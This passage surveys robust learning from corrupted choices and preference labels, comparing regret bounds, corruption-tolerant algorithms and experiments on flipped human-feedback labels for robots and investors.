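To bound the sum of these s_t², Gupta and colleagues build a matrix from the surviving stretches alone and track the trace of its inverse. The trace starts at d, is never negative, and falls by at least s_t²/9 with each surviving stretch, so the sum is at most 9d. The corresponding sum for Cai and colleagues' learner can be as large as 24d². The smaller sum allows steps of order 1/√d instead of 1/d.

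The squared distance starts at no more than R² and cannot end below zero, so

α Σ r_t ≤ R² + (9/8)α² · 9d = (17/8)R².

Dividing by α gives Σ r_t ≤ (51/8)R√d for any number of rounds. For honest picks in the unit ball, the regret is at most twice this amount with R = 1, or 12.75√d. With 100 features, this bound is about 128, compared with 2,078 for Cai and colleagues.

If the learner revoked a stretch before the estimate reached the edge of its slab, the refund might be too small to offset the move. If it took a full step and checked the slabs afterwards, the estimate could overshoot a narrow slab by an arbitrarily large factor, and 2γ_tΔr_t could exceed αr_t. But the learner does not have to stop exactly at the edge. A version for computers with finite precision uses lighter stretches and wider slabs, and revokes a stretch anywhere in the outer half of its slab. Its bound is 21R√d.

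### What changes when answers are false

A false answer can make r_t negative. Let V again be the total amount by which r_t falls below zero. Gupta and colleagues state in their conclusion that the same algorithm handles this case without taking V as an input, and that only one inequality in the proof changes.

The inequality concerns the terms that contain r_t, which sum to (−2α + 2γ_tΔ)r_t. Since |Δ| never exceeds the half-width of the slab, the coefficient of r_t lies between −3α and −α. The sum is therefore at most −αr_t when r_t is positive, as before, and is positive but at most 3α|r_t| when r_t is negative.

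No other step depends on the sign of r_t. The bound on the move and the cancellation of the squares are algebra, and the trace argument holds for any directions of length 1. Adding up all the rounds therefore gives

α · (sum of the positive r_t) ≤ (17/8)R² + 3αV,

and, after dividing by α,

sum of the positive r_t ≤ (51/8)R√d + 3V.

The learner never uses V, and the proof, unlike Cai and colleagues', does not require the estimate to stay within a certain distance of w*.

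For ten features and R = 1, the bounds compare as follows when the user of the older method enters a budget of 1,000:

| Actual V | Older method, budget 1,000 | Revocation, no budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,069 | 20 |
| 20 | 3,129 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 6,069 | 3,020 |

False answers still push the estimate away from w* when the learner uses revocation. In the earlier example with ten features, 300 false answers left Cai and colleagues' learner stuck on the wrong side of zero. The learner that revokes stretches keeps taking steps of about α/2, so the same 300 answers push its estimate about 16 units in the wrong direction. Its steps are just as long when honest answers move the estimate back, so it returns to w* in about 300 more rounds.

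V is about 2,700 here because each false answer violates the inequality by more as the estimate moves away. In this game, V can grow with the square of the number of false answers, so a bound additive in V may not be additive in the number of corrupted rounds.

### The bound for picks

With picks, each false record can do only limited damage. Sakaue explains how to extend the guarantee to picks in a later paper (November 2026). In the unit ball, the learner uses half of each difference δ_t = x_t − x̂_t as its direction, as in the budget-free version of Cai and colleagues' method.

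A bad pick then lowers r_t below zero by at most half the value that the demonstrator lost, so V is at most D/2. The regret against the observed picks is at most twice the signed sum of the r_t, which is the sum of the positive ones minus V. This gives

regret against observed actions ≤ 2(6.375√d + 3V − V) ≤ 12.75√d + 2D,

and adding D gives 12.75√d + 3D against the optimal actions.

A bound in terms of C, the number of corrupted rounds, follows. If w* and the actions lie in the unit ball, two actions are at most 2 apart, so their values differ by at most 2. Only corrupted rounds add to D, and each adds at most 2, so D is at most 2C. The regret against the optimal actions is then at most 12.75√d + 6C.

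With 100 features and ten corrupted rounds, this bound is about 188. Each corrupted round adds at most 6, regardless of the number of features or how much the learner has already learned. For the same case, the version of Cai and colleagues' learner that needs no budget has a bound of 2,980.

### The AI system behind the proof

Colosseum, a fully automated system running on Gemini 4, found the entire original proof. Gupta and colleagues checked the proof, edited it for clarity, and published a Lean 4 verification of the paper's results. Colosseum's raw output also contained the extension to corrupted answers, but Gupta and colleagues left its proof out of the paper to keep the focus on the geometric idea.

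*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates many candidate arguments in parallel, searches them for errors, and then repeatedly merges random samples of candidates and critiques until one text is left. The system can run on different language models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, it solved 71% of the problems in a benchmark of research-level theorems from theoretical computer science.

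### A square root of D

The bound of 12.75√d + 2D grows in proportion to D, while the older methods with a log T factor have regret of order √D against the observed picks. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, Sakaue combines the advantages of both. The regret against observed actions is of order

√d + d^(1/4) · √D,

with no dependence on T and no need to know D.

Regret against observed picks is a signed sum, in which a recommendation that beats a bad pick counts as negative. In the analysis by Gupta and colleagues, the factor in front of r_t varies between α and 3α in size, so a false answer can weigh three times as much as an honest one. Lighter stretches with wider slabs reduce this imbalance. In Sakaue's version, the ratio of the two factors is 2 − ε to 2 + ε, where ε is set between 0 and 1. A smaller ε reduces how much false answers distort the sum, but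 the lighter stretches also hold the estimate back less, so the other part of the bound grows. For a fixed ε, the regret is of order √d/ε + εD.

The best ε depends on D, so Sakaue runs several copies with ε = 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, and averages their estimates. Copy i starts in round 2^i, so a million rounds need only 20 copies. Every copy learns from every pick, but the algorithm scales the pick's influence slightly up or down depending on how the copy's estimate compares with the average.

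The weights in the average follow a chain of two-way splits. The first divides the weight between copy 0 and all the others, the second between copy 1 and the rest, and so on. A copy with a small ε is far down the chain, but its own bound is already large, and reaching it adds a term of the same order. An ordinary mixture with equal starting weights would add a factor of log log T to this term.

Let d be 100 and D be 10, the most that five corrupted rounds can add up to in the unit ball. Then √d is 10 and d^(1/4)·√D is 3.16 × 3.16 = 10, so the bound is 20 with constants set to one. The table compares it with the other bounds on regret against observed actions for 100 features and a million rounds:

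| D | √d + D | √d + d^(1/4)·√D | d log T + √(D · d log T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,382 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 1,499 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 110 | 2,557 |
| 100,000 | 100,010 | 1,010 | 13,136 |

With the constants from Sakaue's proof, the bound in the unit ball is at least 24,000 even when D is zero, compared with 128 for the single learner of Gupta and colleagues. For 100 features, the square-root bound is the better proven guarantee only when D is above about 170,000. The copies may do much better than their bound in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

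Against the optimal actions, the bound is again of order √d + D.

Sakaue's result also covers other sets of possible objectives. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, log(d + 1) replaces √d, and the regret is of order log(d + 1) + √(D · log(d + 1)). With a million features, log(d + 1) is about 14, compared with 1,000 for √d.

### Answers flipped at random

The same algorithm works for contextual search, the problem of guessing what flats are worth. Suppose each "higher" or "lower" answer is independently false with probability p below one half. Let κ = 1 − 2p, so κ is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for coin flips. Sakaue proves that the expected total absolute error is of order √d/κ² for any number of rounds. The learner does not need to know κ, and no learner can achieve a better order. In 2021, Allen Liu, Renato Paes Leme and Jon Schneider gave a bound of order d²⁵ for fixed p and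 asked for a polynomial-time method.

For 100 features and constants set to one, the bound depends on the error rate as follows:

| False answers | κ | √d/κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 16 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 40 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 250 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 25,000 |

At an error rate of 10%, a million rounds contain about 100,000 false answers, so a bound in terms of C would not be very informative. The total error stays finite because a false answer violates the inequality only by the learner's own error in that round, so false answers do less harm as the learner's guesses improve.

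The proof uses this circularity to bound the expected total error, E. True answers outnumber false ones on average, so the expected signed sum of the r_t is at least κE. The total violation cannot exceed the total error, so the main bound limits the same sum to order √d + √(√d · E). Both bounds can hold only if E is at most of order √d/κ².

For the lower bound, Sakaue gives each of the d weights size 1/√d and a random sign unknown to the learner. The learner needs about 1/κ² answers to find one sign, and until then its average error is of order 1/√d per round. Over all d features, this adds up to √d/κ².

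The upper bound allows the error rate to vary, but each answer must be true with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, whatever happened before. An attacker who falsifies every answer about one kind of flat breaks this condition. The bound in terms of the total violation still applies then, but no longer guarantees a finite total.

### No detection, and a longer computation

Neither method identifies corrupted rounds, so finding out which records are false would require a separate test. The learner revokes a stretch because the estimate has moved. This happens with honest answers too, as in the example where every answer pointed along the first axis, so a revocation is not evidence of tampering, unlike a cycle in the arrow graph. When the learner revokes a stretch, it keeps the current estimate and all the other stretches and never restarts.

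The lower regret requires more computation because the learner has to store the active stretches and check their slabs. In round t, there may be up to t − 1 active stretches. Gupta and colleagues also give a variant that adds no stretch when s_t² is at most 1/(t + 1)⁴. This barely changes the regret and limits the number of active stretches to order d log t. For 100 features, their formula gives a limit of about 53,000 after a million rounds.

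The table gives the average number of arithmetic operations per round for 100 features and a million rounds, with constants set to one. Each method also needs one linear optimization per round to find the recommended action.

| Method | Operations | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, no revocation | d² | 10,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues, all stretches | d² + Td | 100 million |
| Gupta and colleagues, small steps skipped | d² log T | 138,000 |
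| Sakaue, several copies | d(d + T) log T | 1.4 billion |

Sakaue's figure is so high because copies with a small ε can keep many more stretches active. A single copy with a fixed ε needs only about d² log T/ε² operations per round. For a user who expects few bad picks, Gupta and colleagues' variant has the smaller proven bound and the shorter running time. Its running time still grows with log T, and they leave open whether a learner can reach order √d with a running time per round that does not depend on T.

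## Noisy choices: guessing the corruption level, testing the guess and restarting

Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may still order coffee two days out of five, without anyone tampering with the orders. The cycle test would wrongly treat the resulting contradictions as proof of false picks. When honest choices are partly random, a learner can tell ordinary inconsistency from corruption only by counting how often the choices contradict each other.

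### Choices as probabilities

The standard model comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their values:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−difference)).

A difference of 0.1 gives 52%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for people who compare two recorded courses of action.

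Noise lets the learner estimate the length of w* as well as its direction. Doubling all the weights in w* never changes an error-free choice, but under this noise model, it turns a score difference of 1 into 2 and raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option from 73% to 88%.

In this section, the model allows an honest answer to be the worse option, so C counts only the answers that an adversary has altered.

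When choices are noisy, restarting at every contradiction no longer works. If the menu offers A and B in every round and A is worth 1 more than B, the arrow-graph learner would restart about 245 times in 1,000 uncorrupted rounds, discarding everything it has learned each time.

### More contradictions than chance allows

Suppose the learner hypothesizes that A is worth exactly 1 more than B. In 100 uncorrupted comparisons, the person should pick B about 27 times, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The chance of more than 38 picks of B is below 1%, so the learner can reject the hypothesis of no corruption if it sees 39 or more.

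If an adversary changes 20 picks of A to B, this test detects it about 97% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if the adversary changes ten. With more comparisons, the test can detect a smaller share of altered picks, but a larger number can go undetected. That number grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. The threshold is about 100 picks above the average for 10,000 comparisons and about 1,000 above it for a million.

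The test also requires knowing the difference in value between A and B. Otherwise, 47 picks of B in 100 could simply mean that A is worth 0.12 more. Almost any split between two options fits some difference in value, so one pair alone can't reveal corruption.

Comparisons among three options can be checked for consistency, because the differences in value must add up. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 73 of 100, each difference is about 1. A should then be worth about 2 more than C and beat it about 88 times in 100. Because the first two counts are also uncertain, a test at the 1% level rejects the record only if A beats C 72 times or fewer. At 72, the majorities still rank the options A, B, C, so a test that looks for cycles in the majorities would not detect the inconsistency.

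As with the cycle test, a rejected record need not contain false picks, because the person's tastes may not fit the model.

### A guess, and the check that rejects it

A learner can also test a guess about the corruption by checking whether an algorithm that relies on the guess performs as well as it should if the guess were right. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) does this for problems where the learner observes rewards, not choices. The website that chooses which ad to show is an example, if each ad it shows earns a reward between 0 and 1.

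The rewards are noisy, and an adversary can also shift their averages, but it must choose the shifts before it sees which ad the learner shows. The corruption in a round is the largest shift for any ad, shown or not. W is the sum of these largest shifts over all rounds, not a count of corrupted rounds.

The method needs a base algorithm that takes a corruption tolerance θ as input. With constants set to one, this algorithm loses at most √t + θ in t rounds if the corruption it encounters is at most θ.

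Wei and colleagues run one copy of the base algorithm for each of several guesses about W, each double the last. In each round, they randomly choose which copy acts, with probabilities like those used for the layers, so each copy has to tolerate only its share of the corruption.

With a million rounds, the lowest guess is 1,024. If W is 3,000, the first four copies can expect the following:

| Guess | Share of rounds | Expected corruption |
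|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 1,500 |
| 2,048 | 1/4 | 750 |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | 375 |
| 8,192 | 1/16 | 188 |

With a 1% allowance for failure, the published formula gives every copy a tolerance of about 1,027, including a margin for the random draw. The first copy will probably encounter more corruption than this, but the others should be safe.

After each round, the learner compares the copies:

1. It divides each copy's total reward by the copy's share of the rounds. This estimates what the copy would have earned by acting in every round.
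2. For each pair of copies, it adds the regret that the copy with the lower guess is allowed, scaled up in the same way.
3. It subtracts an allowance for chance and corruption from the estimate for the copy with the higher guess.
4. If the copy with the lower guess still comes out behind, the learner rejects the lowest guess of all. It discards every copy, doubles the lowest guess and restarts.

Suppose the first copy earns 0.5 per round on average and the second earns 0.7. Over a million rounds, the scaled totals are 500,000 and 700,000. The gap of 200,000 is larger than the allowances in steps 2 and 3, which add up to about 106,000, so the learner rejects the guess of 1,024. If the first copy earned 0.6 per round, the gap would be 100,000 and the learner would keep the guess, even though it is wrong.

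A correct guess almost never fails this check. If the lowest guess is high enough, so are all the others, and every copy's guarantee holds. Each copy's reward plus its allowed regret is then at least what the best policy would have earned in the same rounds. Another copy can beat the best policy only through chance and corruption, and step 3 subtracts both.

### Why wrong guesses cost little

The learner can leave some wrong guesses unrejected, as long as it keeps any copy from falling far behind. A copy with a high enough guess is always running for comparison.

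That copy may act rarely, which makes its estimated total unreliable. If it acts in a share s of the rounds, the error due to chance is of order √(T/s). The lowest sufficient guess is less than 2W, and the lowest guess overall is at least about √T, so s is at least about √T/(4W). The error is then of order 2√(W√T), which is at most W + √T. The method starts with a guess of about √T instead of 1 because a lower guess would make the comparison less reliable without improving the bound.

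Each run between restarts therefore has regret of at most order √T + W, up to logarithmic factors. The guess doubles at each restart, so there are at most about log₂ T restarts. The total regret against the best policy thus stays within logarithmic factors of √T + W, the bound for an algorithm that knows W from the start.

These factors matter in practice. In the example with a million rounds, √T + W is only 4,000, but a copy can fall about 100,000 behind before the learner rejects its guess.

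Wei and colleagues also give a version for problems where the options never change and one policy is better than all others by at least Δ. It replaces √T with the smaller of √T and 1/Δ. For a million rounds and Δ = 0.1, this reduces the term from 1,000 to 10, ignoring constant factors.

### From rewards to picks

A learner that observes picks can't use this check directly, because it never sees the value of its recommendations. It does see when a recommendation differs from the pick, and if the demonstrator makes no random errors, this is enough to test a guess of the corruption level for any algorithm with a bound on its number of mismatches.

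Suppose an algorithm has at most 100 + 10c mismatches when at most c picks are false. If the learner guesses c = 1 and observes 111 mismatches, the guess must be wrong, so it doubles c and restarts. With 30 false picks, it may reject the guesses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but it never rejects 32. The total is at most 1,235 mismatches, about three times the limit of 400 for a learner that knows the number of false picks.

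This test can't be used with algorithms that limit only the total loss. With Bradley–Terry choices, even predictions made using w* would differ from many honest picks, so the limit would also have to allow for chance.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Other methods reduce the influence of each answer instead of testing for false ones. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that shows a person two options in each round and observes which one the person prefers. The motivating application is training language models on human preferences. Each option's value is linear in a hidden objective vector, and the probability of each answer follows Bradley–Terry or a similar model. An adversary sees both options and the honest answer and may then flip the answer, and C is the number of flips.

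The regret in a round is the total amount by which the two options shown fall short of the best one. Showing good options keeps regret low, but the learner also has to try unfamiliar ones to learn about them. It chooses the pair that maximizes the sum of the two options' estimated values and a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them.

Let φ be the difference between the features of the two options. Without weights, the learner would choose its estimate so that the predicted probabilities match the answers as closely as possible. In this calculation, a flipped answer has the most influence when earlier comparisons reveal little about the direction φ. The learner measures this uncertainty by

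u = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ),

where the matrix Σ adds up the weighted comparisons so far, much like the matrix H in the gradient methods. It then gives the answer a weight of min{1, ρ/u}, so the weight times the uncertainty never exceeds ρ. For four features and 20 flips, the formula gives ρ = √d/C = 0.1, if we set aside a factor for the shape of the probability curve:

| Uncertainty u | Weight | Greatest influence of a flip, weighted | Unweighted |
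|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The 20 flips can shift the weighted estimate by at most 2 on this scale, compared with 20 for the unweighted one. The learner doesn't try to identify false answers, so it also gives less weight to honest answers about unfamiliar options and learns more slowly from them.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, introduced this weighting for rewards, and their proof shows what the slower learning costs. A round's regret is at most about √d times its uncertainty u, so it is enough to add up the uncertainties:

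- In rounds with full weight, they add up to order √(dT), which contributes d√T to the regret.
- In rounds with a lower weight w, u equals wu²/ρ. The sum of wu² is at most of order d log T, so the uncertainties add up to order d log T/ρ. With ρ = √d/C, this contributes dC log T.

For comparisons, Di and colleagues prove a regret bound of order (d√T + dC)/m against the best options, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the smallest slope of the probability curve. They also prove that no learner can do better in general, even if it knows C.

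The factor 1/m can be large. If no option's features have length above 1, it is about 10 for the Bradley–Terry curve when w* has length up to 1, and about 405 when w* can have length 3. The curve is nearly flat where one option is much better. The better option is chosen 95% of the time when the difference is 3 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so the answers contain little information about the size of the difference. A second algorithm for this curve removes m from the √T term, because good options tend to be close in value and the curve is steep there. The factor stays in the term for C, because the adversary can use its flips on comparisons where the curve is flat.

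### When the worst outcomes matter most

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies the same weights to a learner that evaluates a policy by its average result in the worst fraction q of cases. In each of K episodes, the learner runs a policy, and a person compares the result with a fixed reference. The learner receives an upper bound C on the number of flips.

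An error in the estimated values does more damage here if it affects mainly the worst cases, because a case in the worst fraction q counts up to 1/q times as much as in an ordinary average. If the learner knows how its actions affect the world, its regret is of order

(d/m)·√(K/q) + dC/(mq),

apart from lower-order terms and logarithmic factors. For the worst 20% of cases, the first term is about 2.2 times as large as for an ordinary average, and the term for corruption is five times as large.

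Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated problem with nine policies, four possible outcomes and two features. Over 6,000 episodes with 20 flips, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. The average for a version with equal weights was between 5,367 and 5,505. That version must allow for every flip having had the greatest possible influence, so it explores far more.

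The experiment doesn't show that either method has lower regret than a learner that ignores the corruption. Ni and Lai also tested such a learner and report that its regret can be lower over this many episodes. But its estimates were unreliable. The true values should always lie within the learner's margin of error, but with 80 flips they fell outside it at least once in each of the ten trials.

### What a bound on the flips is worth

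The weights depend on C, so a learner that doesn't know C must choose a threshold C̄ in its place. If there are at most C̄ flips, the bound of Di and colleagues holds with C̄ instead of C. If there are more, the only guarantee is that regret grows no faster than T. For ten features and a million rounds, with m and all constants set to one and logarithms left out, the bounds are:

| Flips C | C known | C̄ = 100 | C̄ = 1,000 | C̄ = 10,000 |
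|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | none | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | none | none | 110,000 |

A threshold of √T, which is 1,000 here, at most doubles the bound for clean data. The method of Nika and colleagues, which works on data that has already been collected, also requires the fraction of corrupted data as an input.

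Di and colleagues point out that guessing and restarting can't remove this requirement, because Wei and colleagues' method works only if the adversary chooses its corruption before seeing the learner's action.

He and colleagues prove that when the adversary sees the action first, a learner that doesn't know C must do worse than one that does. If a learner's regret on clean data is at most R, corruption of order R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to T. Their theorem is about rewards, but Di and colleagues use it to argue that a threshold of √T is also the best choice for comparisons.

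A simplified example shows why. A website has one ad worth 0.5 and ten ads worth 0. If its regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, it shows the worthless ads at most 2,000 times in total, so it shows at least one of them no more than 200 times on average. Now suppose this ad is really worth 1, but an adversary changes its reward to 0 whenever the website shows it. The website receives the same data as before, so it behaves the same way. Its regret is now about 500,000, although the adversary has changed only about 200 rewards.

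This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Wei and colleagues, because they measure corruption differently. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Tajdini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strong measure, which counts only changes to the action the learner takes, from a weak measure, which counts the largest planned change to any action. In the example, the strong measure is about 200, while the weak measure is a million because the adversary is ready to change the hidden ad's reward in every round. An appendix to the paper confirms that when the corruption is unknown, guessing and restarting adds only a factor of log T under the weak measure, but no learner can have regret of order √T + C for every C under the strong one.

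The adversary needs so few changes because the website finds out about an ad only by showing it. A learner that observes a demonstrator doesn't have this problem. If the demonstrator chose from all eleven ads in every round, the honest pick would always be the hidden ad, and the adversary would have to alter all million records to conceal it. This helps explain how Gupta and colleagues can learn from picks just as well without knowing the corruption level.

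## Experiments with corrupted preference labels and imperfect demonstrators

Most of the guarantees for learning from choices, including Oki and Sakaue's, have not been tested in experiments with wrong choices. Researchers who train robots or study investors' attitudes to risk have run such experiments, usually with simulated people who compare two options at a time. The errors in these experiments follow fixed random rules, so they are easier to handle than errors made by an adversary who chooses which answers to falsify.

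### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an expert

Suppose four experts compare pairs of robot movements, and one of them tends to prefer the worse movement. Many methods try to filter out such answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TTP that reverses them instead. An expert who is consistently wrong is as informative as one who is consistently right, provided the learner knows to reverse the answers.

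TTP trains a neural network to score movements and learns a trust value α for each expert at the same time. In its model, an expert prefers the higher-scoring of two movements with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)), where Δ is the difference in their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score difference multiplied by the trust value. For Δ = 1, the probability is 73% at a trust of 1, 50% at 0 and 27% at −1.

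Each answer moves the trust value a little. At α = 1 and Δ = 1, an answer in favour of the higher-scoring movement raises it by 0.27 times the step size, and the opposite answer lowers it by 0.73 times the step size. The trust value of an expert who answers at random therefore falls to near 0. If an expert prefers the worse movement 73% of the time, the trust value keeps falling to −1, where the predictions match the answers. From then on, this expert's vote for a movement lowers that movement's score.

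Which experts are hostile can't be determined from the answers alone. Reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every predicted probability the same, but a robot trained on the reversed scores would learn the opposite of what people want. TTP therefore starts with a score of 0 for every movement and equal trust in every expert. The first update counts all answers equally, so the scores move in the direction favored by the larger group of experts.

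Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known correct ranking. They ran each mixture of experts 200 times and counted the runs in which the learned scores had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones:

| Experts | Scores start at zero | Scores start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

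The paper explains the poor results in the last column by saying that random scores already point in an arbitrary direction before the learner sees any answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, not 18%.

The experiments with ten experts covered all 66 mixtures of the three types. Starting from zero, TTP found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered hostile ones, and in about half of runs when the two groups were the same size.

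They also replaced the fully hostile expert with milder ones. TTP still found the right direction in all 200 runs for each type, and the trust it learned depended on how often the fourth expert was right. The middle column gives the probability that this expert is right when the true scores of two movements differ by 1.

| Fourth expert | Chance of a right answer | Learned trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully hostile | 27% | about −0.84 |
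| Half as strongly hostile | 38% | less negative |
| A quarter as strongly hostile | 44% | less negative still |
| Hostile in a random 50% of answers | 50% | about 0 |
| Hostile in a random 25% of answers | 62% | slightly positive |

An expert who is hostile half the time at random gives answers that carry no information, so there is nothing to invert.

In the robot experiments, three experts were reliable and one was hostile, and each labelled different pairs of movements. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TTP reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true scores. PEBBLE, which gives all labels equal weight, and MCP, which blends labels together, both stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TTP's rate. On a running task, TTP scored about 800, while RIME, the best of the other three,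 scored at most 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth expert answered at random. These results are averages over ten runs.

A hostile expert can be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable and three random experts gave a score of 263. Replacing one random expert with a hostile one raised it to 533. The same kind of replacement helped in three of the four mixtures where Hosseini and colleagues could make this comparison.

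The learner received the identity of the expert behind each answer, but not the number of hostile experts or their error rates, and it depended on a reliable majority. Because it assigned each expert a single trust value, an actual adversary could answer honestly about most movements and lie only about the ones that matter. The adversary would keep a high trust value, so the lies would have nearly full weight. No two experts labelled the same pair, so no other answer would directly contradict the lies.

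Inverting a persistent dissenter's answers also assumes that everyone shares one objective. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the dissenter may have different values, in which case inversion would override a legitimate minority view.

### Keeping hypotheses that satisfy most of the labels

If the learner doesn't know who gave each answer, it can allow for a certain share of false ones. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) does this for robots that can already complete a task in several ways, such as passing obstacles on the left or right. The learner adjusts the robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, to match the way a person prefers.

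Each preference label compares two movements and rules out the policies that rank them the other way, so a single false label removes the right policy, as it would from a knowledge set. To illustrate their solution, Vatsa and colleagues take three labels, one of them false, and keep every policy that satisfies at least two.

In the earlier examples, the driver's true weight on speed is p = 0.6. Suppose two correct labels imply that p is above 0.3 and above 0.5, and a false one implies that it is below 0.55.

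| Range of p | Labels satisfied | All three required | Two required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | 1 | removed | removed |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 2 | removed | kept |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 3 | kept | kept |
| 0.55 to 1 | 2 | removed | kept |

Requiring two labels to rule out a value keeps the true value of 0.6, but it also restores the values from 0.30 to 0.50, which a true label had ruled out. The learner can't tell which label is false, so it can't rule out values using a single true label either.

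The user sets a fraction γ, and the learner keeps the policies that satisfy at least a share 1 − γ of the labels. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces this rule and applies it to successive batches of labels. The rule resembles that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which discards a candidate only after more than c contradictions.

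Because RoDiF can't list all policies, it replaces each yes-or-no vote with a smooth curve and improves the policy in small steps. The curve also limits the influence of false labels. In direct preference optimization, the standard method RoDiF builds on, a label has the most influence when the policy strongly contradicts it. If a policy prefers the movement the label rejected by 5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the label's weight in the update is 0.99 in direct preference optimization and 0.007 in RoDiF, where it is then multiplied by a factor that is the same for all labels.

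Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated tasks, reversing the labels for a share of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows how often the robot moved in the preferred way, whether or not it completed the task. When aligning a box, for example, the robot trained on clean labels moved in the preferred way in 90% of runs but completed the task in only 12%. The last column gives the share of the improvement from clean labels that remained when 30% of the labels were reversed.

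| Task | Before training | 0% false | 20% false | 30% false | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 94% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% | 96% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% | 63% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% | 55% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% | 59% |

For the first two tasks, the researchers set γ using the true error rate, for example 0.3 for 20% false labels and 0.4 for 30%. For the other three, they used 0.45 regardless of the error rate, so the learner had only a loose upper limit on it. The learner kept less of the improvement in these three tasks, but the tasks also differ from the first two in other ways, and the rates for stacking are uncertain by about ten percentage points.

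On the obstacle task, CPO did best of the three other methods, reaching 69% with clean labels and 71% when 30% of the labels were false. RoDiF trained better policies than CPO in both cases, but its lead shrank from 19 points to 13, so this comparison doesn't show that RoDiF loses less to false labels. IPO fell from 63% to 58% and SimPO from 43% to 21%.

The guarantee fails when the share of false labels exceeds γ. The obstacle task has 400 labels, so if 80 are false, the right policy satisfies only 320, but γ = 0.1 would require it to satisfy 360. Vatsa and colleagues varied γ with 20% false labels and found that γ had to match or slightly exceed 0.2, and that 0.8 was too permissive.

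A high γ doesn't help once most labels are false. On the block-pushing task, RoDiF still worked well with 45% false labels, but above 50% the robot learned the opposite preference, even though γ was never below the error rate. With 60% false labels and γ = 0.65, a policy has to satisfy only 35% of the labels. The right policy satisfies 40%, so it remains a candidate, but the opposite policy satisfies 60%.

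Random errors also do unusually little damage in this experiment. The 400 labels compare each of 20 preferred movements with each of 20 others. If 20% of the labels are false at random, the chance that at least half of a given movement's 20 labels are false is below 0.3%. An adversary who chose which 80 labels to falsify could make four of the preferred movements lose every comparison.

### An investor who is right 60% of the time

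*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) simulates an investor who repeatedly chooses between two portfolios. The learner tries to identify the investor's risk measure from a list of 19, which includes the loss exceeded in the worst 10% of cases. Unlike the other learners here, it chooses its own questions. In 99% of rounds, it asks the question that best separates its two leading candidates, and in the rest it asks one that separates two candidates picked at random.

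After each of the investor's answers, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by 0.55 if the candidate agrees with the answer and by 0.45 if it doesn't. No answer permanently removes a candidate, as in the density method for contextual search. The candidate with the highest weight agrees with the most answers, so choosing it means treating the fewest answers as errors, as in the Houtman–Maks index.

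When the investor gave the right answer with probability 0.6, the learner made a preliminary identification after about 100 rounds. When that probability was 0.9, the learner was faster and its estimates fluctuated less. The learner did not know either probability. It used factors of 0.55 and 0.45, assuming only that the investor is right at least 55% of the time.

A simplified calculation with two candidates gives similar numbers. If the investor is right with probability p, each question that separates the candidates adds an average of 0.2 × (2p − 1) to the log odds. The table shows how many questions it takes for the average to reach odds of 100 to 1, and how many it would take if the learner knew p and chose its factors to match.

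| Probability of a right answer | Factors 0.55 and 0.45 | Factors matched to p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 115 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 3 |

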